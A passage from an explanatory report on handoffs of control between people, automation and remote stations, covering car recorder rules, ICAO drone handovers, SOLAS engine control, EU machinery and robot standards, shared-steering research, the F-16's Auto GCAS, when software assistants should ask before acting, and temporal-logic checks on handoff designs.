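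The list of causes for switching off also has a gap. It covers the off switch and overrides by steering, braking or accelerating, but not the most ordinary handoff, in which a driver responds to a request by taking the wheel and looking at the road. Manufacturers can record more than the minimum, and they should record this case because the parties may later dispute the car's assessment that the driver was attentive.

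Recorded images would help settle some of these disputes. A May 2026 proposal for the global version of the new rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), sets the recording interval for images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, which would miss the start of a takeover request that began ten seconds before a crash. The British government also points out that the new rules don't require a record of remote termination, so a log might show that the automation stopped but not that someone elsewhere had stopped it.

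In the United States, NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The reports are therefore a poor guide to who was in control at impact. They can include both a driver who took over 20 seconds earlier and one who never touched the wheel.

A crash report can confirm that driver assistance was engaged without explaining why the car stopped. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in live motorway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports list driver assistance as "verified" to have been engaged with the car at 0 mph, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. But Tesla blacked out the description of each crash and the software version as confidential business information,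 so the public can't tell from the reports whether the system stopped the car because it detected an obstacle, because the driver had stopped responding, or for some other reason.

European records are even more limited. ETSC criticizes the EU for having no central agency to collect and investigate such reports. In April 2026 the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's supervised driving system under Regulation 171. Popa reports that the regulator kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request.

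## What do the rules for drones, ships and machines require?

UN Regulation 157 sets out when a car must ask its driver to take over, what counts as a response and what the recorder must log. The main rules for drones, ships and factory machines are much shorter and mostly cover transfers between two places from which people can give commands, with less on transfers between a person and the automation. They generally allow only one place to command at a time, but differ on who may start a transfer, what has to match beforehand and what everyone else can still do.

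### A drone handover, step by step

ICAO's operating rules for drones on international flights are in Part IV of Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international aviation rules. Fiji's national standard contains the same provisions, according to Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Adoption of the first edition of Annex 6 Part IV* (2025). In section 4.4.12, the operator (the company or agency that runs the flights) has to write procedures for handovers between stations. The section's main requirements are:

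| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before | The drone's airworthiness certificate names the receiving station's type |
| Before | The drone is within link coverage of both stations, and the two pilots can talk with as little delay as possible |
| Before | The receiving pilot knows the air traffic clearance, nearby traffic, weather, link status and any faults |
| Before | The receiving station's settings match the configuration of the aircraft |
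| During | Only one station actively controls the drone |
| During | The giving station can keep or regain control if the handover fails |
| After | The receiving pilot confirms having control, and only then does the giving pilot stop being responsible |

The settings must match the aircraft itself, which helps if the other console has frozen. But an operator can meet this requirement with a checklist, which the Nogales crew already had.

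The requirement might not have applied at Nogales anyway, because the pilot moved between two consoles in the same room. If an authority counted those as one station, his move would not be a handover between stations. It would not be a change of pilots at a single station either, which a separate section covers. That section requires a similar briefing but no check of the settings, which makes sense if the new pilot sits down at the same controls. Neither section would then require the levers to match.

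There is no agreed figure for link coverage yet. *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Diotalevi, 2026) lists performance values for the command link among the work that ICAO's drone panel still has to do. Until ICAO publishes them, each operator and its national authority must decide how good a link the receiving station needs before a handover can begin.

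The operator must also have operational control of every station involved, so a drone can't pass between two companies' stations in mid-flight unless one operator controls both.

The limit of one controlling station at a time is a binding standard. A companion provision that the receiving station should send no commands until it has control is only a recommendation in the version from the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji. An arbiter aboard the drone would enforce the limit whether or not the receiving pilot followed the recommendation. Without an arbiter, the limit depends on the pilot following it.

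### Responsible for a drone that someone else is flying

The receiving pilot, at station B, can't truthfully confirm having control until the drone responds to that station, so for a few seconds the pilot at station A is still responsible for a drone controlled from station B.

Suppose each message takes half a second by satellite, and the drone starts to obey B at time zero:

| Time | Event | Station in command | Responsible pilot |
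|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The drone switches to B | B | A's |
| 0.5 s | B's pilot sees that B has control and makes a small turn | B | A's |
| 1.0 s | The drone begins to turn | B | A's |
| 4.5 s | B's pilot has watched three seconds of the turn | B | A's |
| 6.0 s | B's pilot has told A's pilot, "I have control" | B | B's |

At 50 metres per second, the drone flies 300 metres in those six seconds. If B's pilot makes a bad turn in that time, A's pilot is responsible for it. This seems to break the principle that nobody should have more responsibility than authority.

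ICAO keeps A's pilot responsible until the confirmation so that someone who was flying the drone a moment ago is still watching it. Passing responsibility earlier would be worse. If it passed before the switch, B's pilot would be responsible for a drone that did not yet respond to B's commands. If it passed at the switch, B's pilot would be responsible before knowing whether B's controls worked, and A's pilot could leave while the handover was failing.

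The overlap is a safeguard as long as A's pilot can take control back at once, without B's agreement. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, A's pilot then still has the authority to pre-empt, and so can act on the responsibility they hold. The ICAO rules cover most of this by requiring A to keep link coverage, a voice connection and a way to regain control, but they don't specify how quickly A must be able to regain it. If that takes 20 seconds and a call to a satellite station, A's pilot is responsible for something they can't prevent.

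When the Predator was lost in March 2016, its second console had taken command with the throttle at idle, and the pilot and the instructor each thought the other was responsible. ICAO's rule would have kept one named person responsible until somebody had confirmed control. That would have helped only if both men had known who that person was. Even then, they could not have returned control to the first console, which had frozen.

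The rule also doesn't cover what to do if no confirmation comes. B's pilot may be unable to fly the drone, or may be flying it normally with a dead telephone line. If A's pilot takes control back in the second case, B's controls stop working without warning. An operator can prepare for this by setting a time limit, say ten seconds, after which A takes the drone back and the arbiter notifies B. The arbiter's record lets both pilots see which station the drone obeys even when they can't speak to each other, though responsibility still depends on the spoken confirmation.

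If A's pilot has collapsed, there may be nobody to start the handover. Operators must have a procedure for incapacitated crew, but the handover section doesn't specify who is allowed to start a takeover in that case.

### Have the drone rules taken effect?

Part IV became effective in July 2024, and countries were due to apply it from 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. ICAO has probably moved that date to November 2030.

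In late 2024, the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, was concerned that companion rules on air traffic management, collision avoidance and the command link would not be ready in time. For that reason, it considered a start in November 2028 and later settled on November 2030, according to IFATCA's *Report of the Liaison Officer to the ICAO Air Navigation Commission* (2026). The report mentions no fault in the handover procedure.

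The commission can only recommend a new date, and ICAO's governing Council decides. EU governments prepared to support a postponement at the Council's spring session, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026). The amendment was fourth on the agenda for 27 March 2026 in ICAO's *Order of Business for the Fourth Meeting* (2026). The Council adopted aircraft noise and emissions standards from the same agenda that day, according to CAPA's *ICAO adopts 'much more demanding environmental rules' for new aircraft* (2026). Adoption of the amendment is therefore likely but unconfirmed, because an agenda doesn't record a vote and Diotalevi still described the postponement as a proposal in April.

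Countries apply ICAO standards through their own law and can notify ICAO where their rules differ, so the start date may vary by country. In its notice, the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji gave 26 November 2026 as the date for its version.

ICAO's drone panel approved the last of the companion rules in March 2026. Diotalevi, who represents air traffic controllers on the panel, had led a "stress test" of the rules, a tabletop exercise that looked for gaps and unclear wording. ICAO's secretariat had asked that the exercise not examine whether the rules were safe, and it did not, so it is weak evidence that they would prevent an accident.

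### Who controls a ship's engines?

Merchant ships have had a similar rule for decades. It is in the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), in chapter II-1, regulation 31, and applies to ships whose engines the crew can control from the bridge:

- Only one location can have remote control of the engines at a time.
- An indicator at each location shows which one is in control.
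- Only someone in the main machinery space or its control room can transfer control between there and the bridge.
- The system must prevent the thrust from changing significantly during a transfer.
- If the remote control fails, an alarm sounds and the propeller normally keeps its preset speed and direction until the crew take local control.

SOLAS is stricter about keeping thrust steady during a handover than ICAO is about matching settings. A drone operator has to write a procedure, which a hurried pilot may skip, but a shipbuilder has to install equipment that prevents a "significant" change in thrust. The shipbuilder can do this by having the levers matched before the handover or by holding the engine's speed. The regulation doesn't define "significant", so the ship's flag state or the inspectors working for it have to judge.

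The engine room can take control of the engines from the bridge, but not the other way round. The engineers can see and hear the machinery, and they may need to take over when the bridge's controls have failed. SOLAS does not require the bridge to accept a transfer, so an engineer could in principle hand control to the bridge when nobody there was expecting it. The indicator would show the change, but the bridge officers might not notice it.

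This regulation would not have prevented the John S McCain collision. SOLAS generally exempts warships, and the regulation covers engines, whereas the crew lost track of the steering. Even for engines, SOLAS allows several connected control positions within one location. The helm and the lee helm were both on the bridge, so moving throttle control between them would not have counted as a transfer between locations.

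The McCain's steering also met the two basic conditions that SOLAS sets for engines. Only one station could control the rudder at a time, and the screens showed which one. A new system designed to meet only those two conditions could have the same flaw.

### Autonomous ships and their masters

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for remotely controlled and autonomous ships. The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary and covers only cargo ships, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Under the code, a ship is autonomous if its technology is designed and verified to control actions without human intervention.

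Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when ashore. An IMO working group had already agreed in 2023 that several people could serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time.

A rule about the master establishes who is responsible for a ship, but not which station controls it. The McCain had one captain throughout the emergency, and he was on the bridge, but that did not determine which station had control. Similarly, one master in an office could be responsible for a ship while two remote operations centres both sent it commands.

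Suppose the master works at a centre in Rotterdam, and a colleague in Singapore is due to take over at the end of the shift. They must transfer both the master's responsibility and control of the rudder and engines. If the responsibility moves first, the colleague is responsible for a ship that Rotterdam still controls. ICAO's sequence would work here too, with the Rotterdam master staying responsible until Singapore confirms control of every function. A ship usually leaves more time for this check than a drone does, but the crew should still avoid starting it just before a bend in a channel.

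The code has new requirements for connectivity and remote operations centres. IMO's announcement doesn't describe a procedure for moving control between a ship and a centre, or between two centres, so it doesn't show how well the code handles the Rotterdam example.

Ships that follow the code must still comply with the older SOLAS rules, which may be hard to apply. A crewless ship has nobody in the machinery space to transfer control of the engines to the bridge, and it may have no bridge. The shipowner and the flag state would need to agree on what replaces that step. They could keep the purpose of the old rule by putting the arbiter next to the engine and having it select which location controls the engine.

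IMO plans to use experience with the voluntary code to write a binding one. Its Maritime Safety Committee is due to restart a working group in December 2026 to organise this trial phase. IMO then plans to start drafting the binding code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. If shipowners recorded every transfer of control during the trials, including those that failed without causing an accident, IMO could base the binding rules on how often each kind of mistake happens.

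### One person can start a machine, but others can stop it

Some machines have several control positions, such as a crane that an operator can drive from a cab or with a radio controller. Under the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, "the use of one of them precludes the use of the others", except for stop controls and emergency stops. A new Machinery Regulation keeps this rule and is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027.

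The exception to exclusive control lets anyone at either position stop the crane. Suppose the cab operator has control and is lowering a beam but can't see a worker underneath. Someone on the ground with the radio controller can see the worker and can stop the crane without first asking for control, though only the cab operator can move the beam.

Several people can share the power to stop the crane because their stop commands don't conflict. If two people steer, they can give commands that the crane can't carry out together. A stop command can conflict with a start command, so the directive gives stop controls priority. An emergency stop also stays in force until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it may permit a restart but not cause one.

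This works for a crane because standing still is usually safe. A drone in flight has no equivalent, and ICAO's handover section contains no exception for stopping. Ships are somewhere in between. SOLAS requires the bridge to have an emergency stop for the engines, independent of the normal engine controls, but stopping the engines does not quickly stop the ship.

The European rule does not specify how control passes from one position to another. If the cab operator goes to lunch and leaves the cab controls active, the radio operator can stop the crane but not operate it. The manufacturer could fit a key switch that the cab operator must turn before leaving, or let the radio operator take over after the cab controls have been idle for a while. Both designs could comply, but the second carries more risk of the crane moving while the cab operator still expects to be in control.

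The directive also requires radio-controlled machines to respond only to signals from the intended control units, which resembles authentication, and to stop automatically if they don't receive correct signals, which resembles a lease. A self-driving or remotely driven machine that can stop quickly where it is can therefore be safer without a holder than a car on a motorway would be.

### The robot standard

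The rules for industrial robots apply a stricter version of the same idea. To teach a robot a new movement, a worker may have to stand inside its safety fence with a *pendant*, a hand-held controller. If a colleague outside pressed "start", the robot could kill the worker.

ISO 10218-1, an international safety standard for industrial robots, has a clause called "single point of control" to prevent this. The 2011 edition, which ISO revised in 2025, requires that while the pendant has control, nobody can start the robot or change which device has control from anywhere else. The worker in danger can therefore keep control until choosing to give it up, which makes a takeover like those in the McCain's backup mode impossible by design.

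The pendant also has an *enabling device*, a switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position, so the switch works like a lease that the worker, rather than software, has to keep renewing. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either.

The standard is voluntary, but a product that follows a standard on the EU's official list is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. A manufacturer that uses a different method has to show in another way that its robot is safe.

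### What the rules have in common

The four sets of rules agree most on what happens during a handoff and least on what comes before and after:

| Rules | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, drones | Briefing, matched settings, two working links | One station in control; the old one can regain it | The receiving pilot confirms and becomes responsible |
| SOLAS, ship engines | No check of the receiving crew | One location in control; thrust stays steady | Indicators show who has control |
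| EU law, machines | No check of the receiving operator | One position in control, but others can stop the machine | No confirmation |
| ISO 10218-1, robots | The worker selects pendant control | The pendant shuts out every other way to start motion | The worker decides when to give up control |

ICAO's procedure is the only one of the four that specifies when responsibility passes. It also requires the most of the receiving person, who must be qualified for the aircraft, the station and that part of the flight. None of the four requires evidence that this person is alert at the moment of handover, which Regulation 157 does require for drivers.

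A designer could combine the strengths of all three sets of rules. The receiving pilot would confirm control, as under ICAO's rules for drones. The equipment would prevent a sudden change during the transfer, as on ships, and people nearby could still trigger a safe fallback, as with factory machines.

### Handoffs to and from the automation

ICAO defines a handover as a transfer of control from one remote pilot station to another, so its handover section doesn't cover a pilot switching on an automatic flight mode or automation dropping out of one. The automation may also act without a handover. Diotalevi reports that amendments to other ICAO rules will warn interceptor crews that a drone may turn away from them by itself, because its collision-avoidance system stays on even after the drone loses its control link.

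The drone briefing has no separate item for which automatic modes are on. An operator might include them when matching the settings, but the wording is unclear. The modes matter because they can make a wrong setting more dangerous, as the airspeed hold did on the Predator lost in 2016.

Ships have more specific rules, at least for the autopilot. Chapter V of SOLAS requires a responsible officer to make or supervise every change between automatic and manual steering. In heavy traffic or poor visibility, the crew must be able to take manual control immediately, with a qualified helmsman ready to take over. IMO's performance standard for these autopilots calls for a changeover within three seconds, using no more than two controls. A supervised changeover might have helped the new helmsmen on the Navy ship who assumed that the autopilot was steering. On a crewless ship, the standby helmsman would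 have to work remotely over a radio link.

Under the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, switching a robot out of automatic mode makes it stop, and the worker then restarts it by hand. This avoids most of the difficulty of handing over control, because the robot is standing still while control is unclaimed.

Under the new EU regulation, the supervisory function of a self-driving machine, such as a driverless tractor, may only let a remote supervisor start it, stop it or send it to a safe position. Routine supervision therefore doesn't need a steering handoff. If the tractor gets stuck in a ditch, somebody still has to drive it out, and the manufacturer has to design that handoff separately.

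## Should one party always hold control, and who should prevail?

The rules for drones, ship engines and factory machines allow commands from only one place at a time. In many cars, however, lane-keeping support adds torque to the steering wheel while the driver is turning it. Engineers disagree about whether a person and the automation should ever operate the same control at the same time, and about which should prevail when their commands conflict.

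### One holder or two?

Responsibility is easier to trace when only one party can steer at a time, because the record of who was steering also shows who chose what the machine did. When the machine mixes two parties' commands, it may do something that neither chose.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, add practical objections to mixed control. It depends on accurately predicting what the person intends, usually with hand-tuned rules, and it requires the person to keep giving input, which is tiring on a long task. When one party holds control, the person can supervise and step in only when necessary.

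If a person and a machine both steer all the time, they never have to hand over control, and each can compensate for the other's mistakes. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) points out that complete transfers of control take time and that people often misread who is responsible during them. Whether combining inputs works better than handing over control depends on how the machine combines them.

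### Why an average can hit the obstacle

The simplest method is a weighted average:

u = αh + (1 − α)a

Here *h* is the human's command, *a* is the automation's, and *u* is what the machine carries out. The human's share, α, lies between 0 and 1. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, describe α as the degree of authority, which a designer can fix or let vary. At α = 1 the human is the only holder, and at α = 0 the automation is. (Airbus sidesticks add the two inputs instead of averaging them.)

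Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is heading for the middle of an obstacle 2 metres wide. The car will miss it only if the car's centre moves more than 1.9 metres to one side. The driver steers for a point 2.5 metres to the left, and the automation steers for a point 2.5 metres to the right.

| Human's share α | Where the car passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.5 m to the left | Misses |
| 0.9 | 2.0 m to the left | Misses by 10 cm |
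| 0.7 | 1.0 m to the left | Hits |
| 0.5 | Straight ahead | Hits the middle |
| 0.1 | 2.0 m to the right | Misses by 10 cm |

Both plans were safe, but the car hits the obstacle at any α between 0.12 and 0.88 because the plans pass it on opposite sides and their average falls between them. If both had steered left, one by 2.1 metres and the other by 2.9, the average of 2.5 would have been safe.

The remedy is to choose a side before calculating a path. Tabassum and Bai do something similar for a drone whose remote pilot's commands arrive late. If a delayed command to avoid another aircraft is no longer safe, the software first searches for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction, such as a steeper climb. If there is none, it looks for one in the same plane, such as a descent, and finally for any safe manoeuvre. In simulations, the software followed the pilot's preferred approach 84 percent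 of the time. The drone always flies a manoeuvre that the software has checked, rather than an unchecked midpoint between two plans.

### Feeling the other through the wheel

*Haptic shared control* combines inputs through forces on the steering wheel. A motor turns the wheel towards the automation's chosen angle while the driver turns it towards hers. If both behave roughly like springs, the wheel settles where the two forces balance:

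wheel angle = (*k*ₕ × driver's angle + *k*ₐ × automation's angle) ÷ (*k*ₕ + *k*ₐ)

The stiffness of the driver's arms is *k*ₕ and the stiffness of the motor is *k*ₐ. The result is the same weighted average as before, with α = *k*ₕ ÷ (*k*ₕ + *k*ₐ), but now the driver can change α with her muscles. If her arms are as stiff as the motor, her share is 0.5. If she tenses them until they are nine times as stiff, it rises to 0.9, just enough to miss the obstacle in the example. If she relaxes, the motor does most of the steering.

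She can also feel the motor pulling against her, so she can notice a disagreement before the car has moved far. The automation can measure how far she has turned the wheel. The system that Bhardwaj and colleagues built at the University of Michigan replanned several times a second, starting each plan from the current wheel angle. Once a driver had begun to steer left, the system was more likely to plan a path to the left.

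To test this system, 11 people drove a simulated vehicle at a steady 10 metres per second along a track with ten obstacles on its centreline. Each obstacle came into view four seconds ahead. On every run, the researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and two others from the automation, so at least one of them could detect each obstacle. The drivers knew about this in advance.

The study compared three schemes, with three runs of each. In haptic sharing, the driver and the motor both acted on the wheel throughout. In "Autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. In "Active Safety", the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and took over. The table shows how many obstacles the vehicle hit under each scheme.

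| Scheme | Visible to both | Hidden from the driver | Hidden from the automation | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic sharing | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 1.8% |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 3.0% |
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 6.7% |
| Driver alone | 0 of 264 | 66 of 66 | – | 20% |
| Automation alone | 0 of 24 | – | 6 of 6 | 20% |

Any of the three schemes was better than having one party drive alone, but the three did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.398). The gap between six hits with haptic sharing and ten with Autopilot is too small to show that haptic sharing is safer. Drivers using haptic sharing also swerved less widely around the obstacles they avoided, by a small but statistically significant margin, which is better evidence in its favor.

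Active Safety did significantly worse than the other two when only the automation could detect the obstacle. Drivers often held the wheel against the motor, so the automation could not always steer around the obstacle, even though it had the authority to. In a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels, the automation could have steered regardless of the driver's grip.

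Working together also caused new mistakes. The pairs hit nine obstacles that both parties could detect, while neither hit any of these when driving alone. The test hid four in ten obstacles, so the drivers had reason to stay alert. But on a real road, a driver might go months without a fault and hold the wheel so loosely that the motor does nearly all the steering.

### The case for letting the machine prevail

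Many designers hold that the human must have final authority. The person is usually responsible for the outcome and may know something the sensors have missed. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic supports this view, since it requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, say that who should have control depends on the situation. Authority is of little use to a driver who has no time to exercise it, and it may be unwise to blame her afterwards because she formally had it. They compare a computer that warns the driver with one that acts.

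Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver doesn't react. Let *d* be the chance that the computer correctly recognises both facts, and *r* the chance that the driver responds to a warning in time. The chances of preventing the crash are then:

with a warning: *d* × *r*

with automatic braking: *d*

If *d* is 0.95 and *r* is 0.7, a warning prevents about 67 of every 100 crashes and automatic braking prevents 95. Automatic braking always prevents at least as many crashes as a warning, because drivers don't always respond to warnings.

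The computer can also mistake a safe situation for a dangerous one. A needless warning is annoying, but needless braking may cause a collision from behind. If 100 of 100,000 situations are dangerous and the computer misjudges one percent of the safe ones, automatic braking prevents 28 or 29 more crashes than warnings do, but it also brakes needlessly 999 times. It is then worth having only if a crash is at least 35 times as bad as a needless stop, which may well be true on a quiet road but is less clear in dense, fast traffic.

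The computer can reduce these errors by waiting for more information before it decides. Waiting favours braking over warning the driver, because braking may still work when a warning would leave the driver too little time to respond.

Inagaki and Sheridan treat blocking a driver's action as a separate problem. Suppose a driver starts to change lanes in front of a faster car. With *hard protection*, the computer ignores her steering for a while. With *soft protection*, it stiffens the wheel, but she can overcome the resistance and change lanes anyway. Hard protection prevents more crashes when the computer is right, but it blocks a good lane change when the computer is wrong.

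In simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may welcome a machine that does what they have failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They propose combining the two kinds of authority, so that the machine can act without permission and the person can take back control.

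### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

Many F-16 fighter jets have such an arrangement, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and constantly calculates a path for pulling up. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it takes control when that path is about to meet the highest points ahead. Asia Times reports that the system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is at a safe altitude.

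The US Air Force had 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which F-16s flew into the ground, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. In tests that ended in 2010, the automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled up 1,670 times without a failure, Air Combat Command reports. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It also projects that the system can prevent 98 percent of deaths from flying into the ground.

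Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, describes a case in which requiring human consent would have been fatal, since the pilot could neither act nor agree. Fighter Sweep recounts a save in which the recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, a speed at which an aircraft covers that distance in about eight seconds.

According to Defence Blog, the system has an override function, so a pilot who is awake can still refuse the recovery. The system acts first, but the pilot prevails if able to use the override. The override must require a deliberate action, because if ordinary pressure on the stick were enough, an unconscious pilot slumped against it could cancel the recovery.

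Automatic intervention is easier to get right in an F-16 than in a car. The ground doesn't move, the map shows where it is, and a needless climb is usually harmless. A car's system has to predict what other drivers will do, and braking needlessly can be dangerous if a lorry is close behind. The F-16's record is good evidence for a late, brief intervention that the person can cancel, but it doesn't show that a car should be able to refuse a lane change. A full assessment would also need to include how often the F-16's system has pulled up needlessly in service.

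More air forces are adopting it. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. Israel is buying it for its F-16s, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026).

### Detecting a conflict

A fixed rule about who prevails is simple, but the better controller may change from moment to moment. Several research groups have tried using software to determine when to transfer control.

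Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority sharing in human-robot systems*, start by detecting conflicts. They represent everything a plan depends on, such as the steering, the battery or a safe distance from obstacles, as a *Petri net*. In this type of diagram, tokens move between places according to fixed rules, and their positions show the current state. The software looks for two arrangements of tokens that should never occur. In one, two parties are using something that only one can use at a time. In the other, something has failed while a party is still using it.

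When the software finds a conflict, it goes through these steps:

1. It looks for a new plan that achieves both parties' goals without changing anyone's authority.
2. If there is none, it also considers plans that change who may take what. For example, if the operator drives too close to an obstacle, the robot may gain the right to take over the steering.
3. If that fails too, it gives up one or more goals.

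Neither forbidden arrangement covers steering that nobody is using. To also catch unclaimed control, a designer would have to add a rule that a moving vehicle's steering must always have a user.

The new plan can include informing the operator, which was the purpose of the battery message in the Toulouse robot experiments.

Mercier and colleagues also give each person's eye-tracking results from the first of those experiments, which had no such message. They count 14 operators, one more than Tessier and Dehais. Ten kept trying to identify the target and did not understand the conflict, although seven of them had looked at one or two of the three changes on the screen. The four who understood it had all looked at the battery icon (the cause) and at least one sign that the robot was heading home (the effect). With so few people, this is only a hint that a warning should give the reason for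 a change of control as well as announce it.

The method assumes that software can infer what a person is doing and what she has noticed from her commands and gaze. It also assumes she will cooperate once she understands, but two operators in the second experiment did not.

### Planning who should drive next

A planner can also prepare for a handoff before any conflict arises. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) describes a planner whose description of the situation includes who is in control. Each decision covers both what to do now and who should be in control next. Exactly one party is in control at any time, and an attempted transfer may fail.

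Suppose a car can take a 10-minute route on which the driver has to take over halfway, or a 14-minute route that it can drive entirely by itself. If the driver doesn't take over, the car pulls over and the trip takes 30 minutes.

| Chance that the driver takes over | Average time on the short route | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 minutes | Short |
| 80% | 14 minutes | Either |
| 60% | 18 minutes | Long |

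Driver drowsiness is a reason to choose a different road before setting off and to sound a louder alarm later.

The model allows for a driver who is distracted or slow to respond, and its software estimates her condition from imperfect sensors. But it assumes she can drive on every road once she has taken over. It also assumes the car can always abandon a transfer safely by pulling over, which is not true in a tunnel or a lane with no hard shoulder. Control can change hands only when the plan calls for it, so the model doesn't cover a driver who suddenly grabs the wheel.

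When the pilot is remote, the planner has to decide how long to wait for a command. Tabassum and Bai calculated that a drone that meets another aircraft can usually hold its course safely for 5 to 10 seconds while the pilot's command is delayed. In 10,000 simulated encounters, this waiting rule caused no near-collisions, and the drone's own avoidance system took over about 83 percent less often. The simulated pilot was a software model based on earlier experiments. The method assumes that real pilots would respond similarly and that their commands are worth waiting for.

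### What an override costs

Banik and Hovakimyan's August 2026 paper adds the chance that a person will intervene. While the automation is in control, there are three main options. Let *D* be the future cost the team would save if the human took over, *h* the human's cost of taking over, *a* the automation's cost of requesting a handoff, and *p* the chance that the human goes through with an override.

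| Option | Expected saving |
|---|---|
| Leave the automation in control | 0 |
| The human overrides | *pD* − *h* |
| Both take part in a handoff | *D* − *h* − *a* |

An override is better than doing nothing if *D* is more than *h* ÷ *p*. An agreed handoff is better still if *D* is more than *a* ÷ (1 − *p*), because it is certain to succeed. There is room for an override between these limits only if:

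*p* ≥ *h* ÷ (*h* + *a*)

With their values of *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. If *p* is 0.7, an override is the best choice for savings between 0.43 and 0.67. If *p* is below 0.6, an override is never the best choice, and the designer has to arrange an agreed handoff, alert the person, or make it easier for her to take over.

They tested this on a simulated drone descending to a set altitude. Their method had an average cost of 40.5, which was 6 percent lower than when the simulated human always flew (43.2) and 11 percent lower than when the automation always did (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35 and 47 percent, which contradicts its table. A rule that switched to the human whenever the drone was too far off target did worst, at 55.3, because it ignored the cost of switching.

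The human in this test was a second automatic controller with a preset chance of intervening. The theory assumes that a single number can represent a person's trust, workload and attention, and that the person and the automation have the same goal. The simulated flight lasted only three seconds, and control changed hands 1.8 times on average. Drivers take about 2.7 seconds to respond to a single takeover request, so a real person could hardly have kept up. The threshold is a useful way to think about overrides, but the test doesn't show that the method would help a human pilot.

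### Agents on a user's computer

The same questions arise when a software assistant works in someone's email, calendar and files. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI agents, applies ideas about transfer of control to such assistants. An assistant has to decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or hand the task back. It also has to allow for slow replies and actions already under way.

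A user may be happy for an assistant to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. Asking about everything would make it safe but nearly useless. One simple rule is to ask when:

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the interruption

Suppose the assistant is wrong five percent of the time and answering a question takes the user one minute. If a wrongly moved appointment takes five minutes to fix, acting without asking wastes 15 seconds on average, so the assistant should act. If a wrongly cancelled meeting wastes two hours, the average loss is six minutes, so it should ask.

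The rule assumes that the user's answer will be right. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval are a burden, and that asking doesn't help if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to judge. A user who approves the fortieth request without reading it is like a driver who rests her hands on the wheel while thinking about something else. Mirsky and colleagues therefore want users to be able to set limits in advance, such as which tools the assistant may use, without specifying every action.

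They also recommend that the software around an agent record both who is responsible for what and how the task is progressing. Without a record of responsibility, a user can take over an email while the agent still has an old draft waiting to be sent. An arbiter in the mail program could reject that draft based on its grant number, as a car would reject a late steering command.

Pausing is usually a safer fallback for such an agent than for a car, but not always. If the agent has cancelled one flight and is waiting for permission to book another, the user may assume the trip is settled while the last seats sell out.

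## How can a handoff design be checked before people depend on it?

A handoff has to work even when messages arrive late, parts fail and people misread their screens. A few hundred successful trials can't show that it will, because a dangerous sequence of events may occur only once in a million handoffs. Designers can learn more by writing down exactly what must never happen, then searching a simplified model of the system for any way it could.

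### Four properties

Engineers often write such rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about time. The symbol □ means "at every moment", and ◇ with a time limit means "at some point within that limit". The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". In the table, A means that station A acts as holder, B that station B does, and F that the fallback controller does.

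| Property | In words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | Two stations never act as holder at once | □ ¬(A ∧ B) |
| Short gap | Control is never unclaimed for longer than *T* | □ ◇≤*T* (A ∨ B ∨ F) |
| Answered request | Every request gets a grant or a refusal within *R* | □ (request → ◇≤*R* (grant ∨ refusal)) |
| Correct display | No display stays wrong for longer than *D* | □ ◇≤*D* (display = arbiter's record) |

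The one-holder rule also has to cover each station paired with the fallback. Without the time limits, a grant that arrived a week later would count as an answer.

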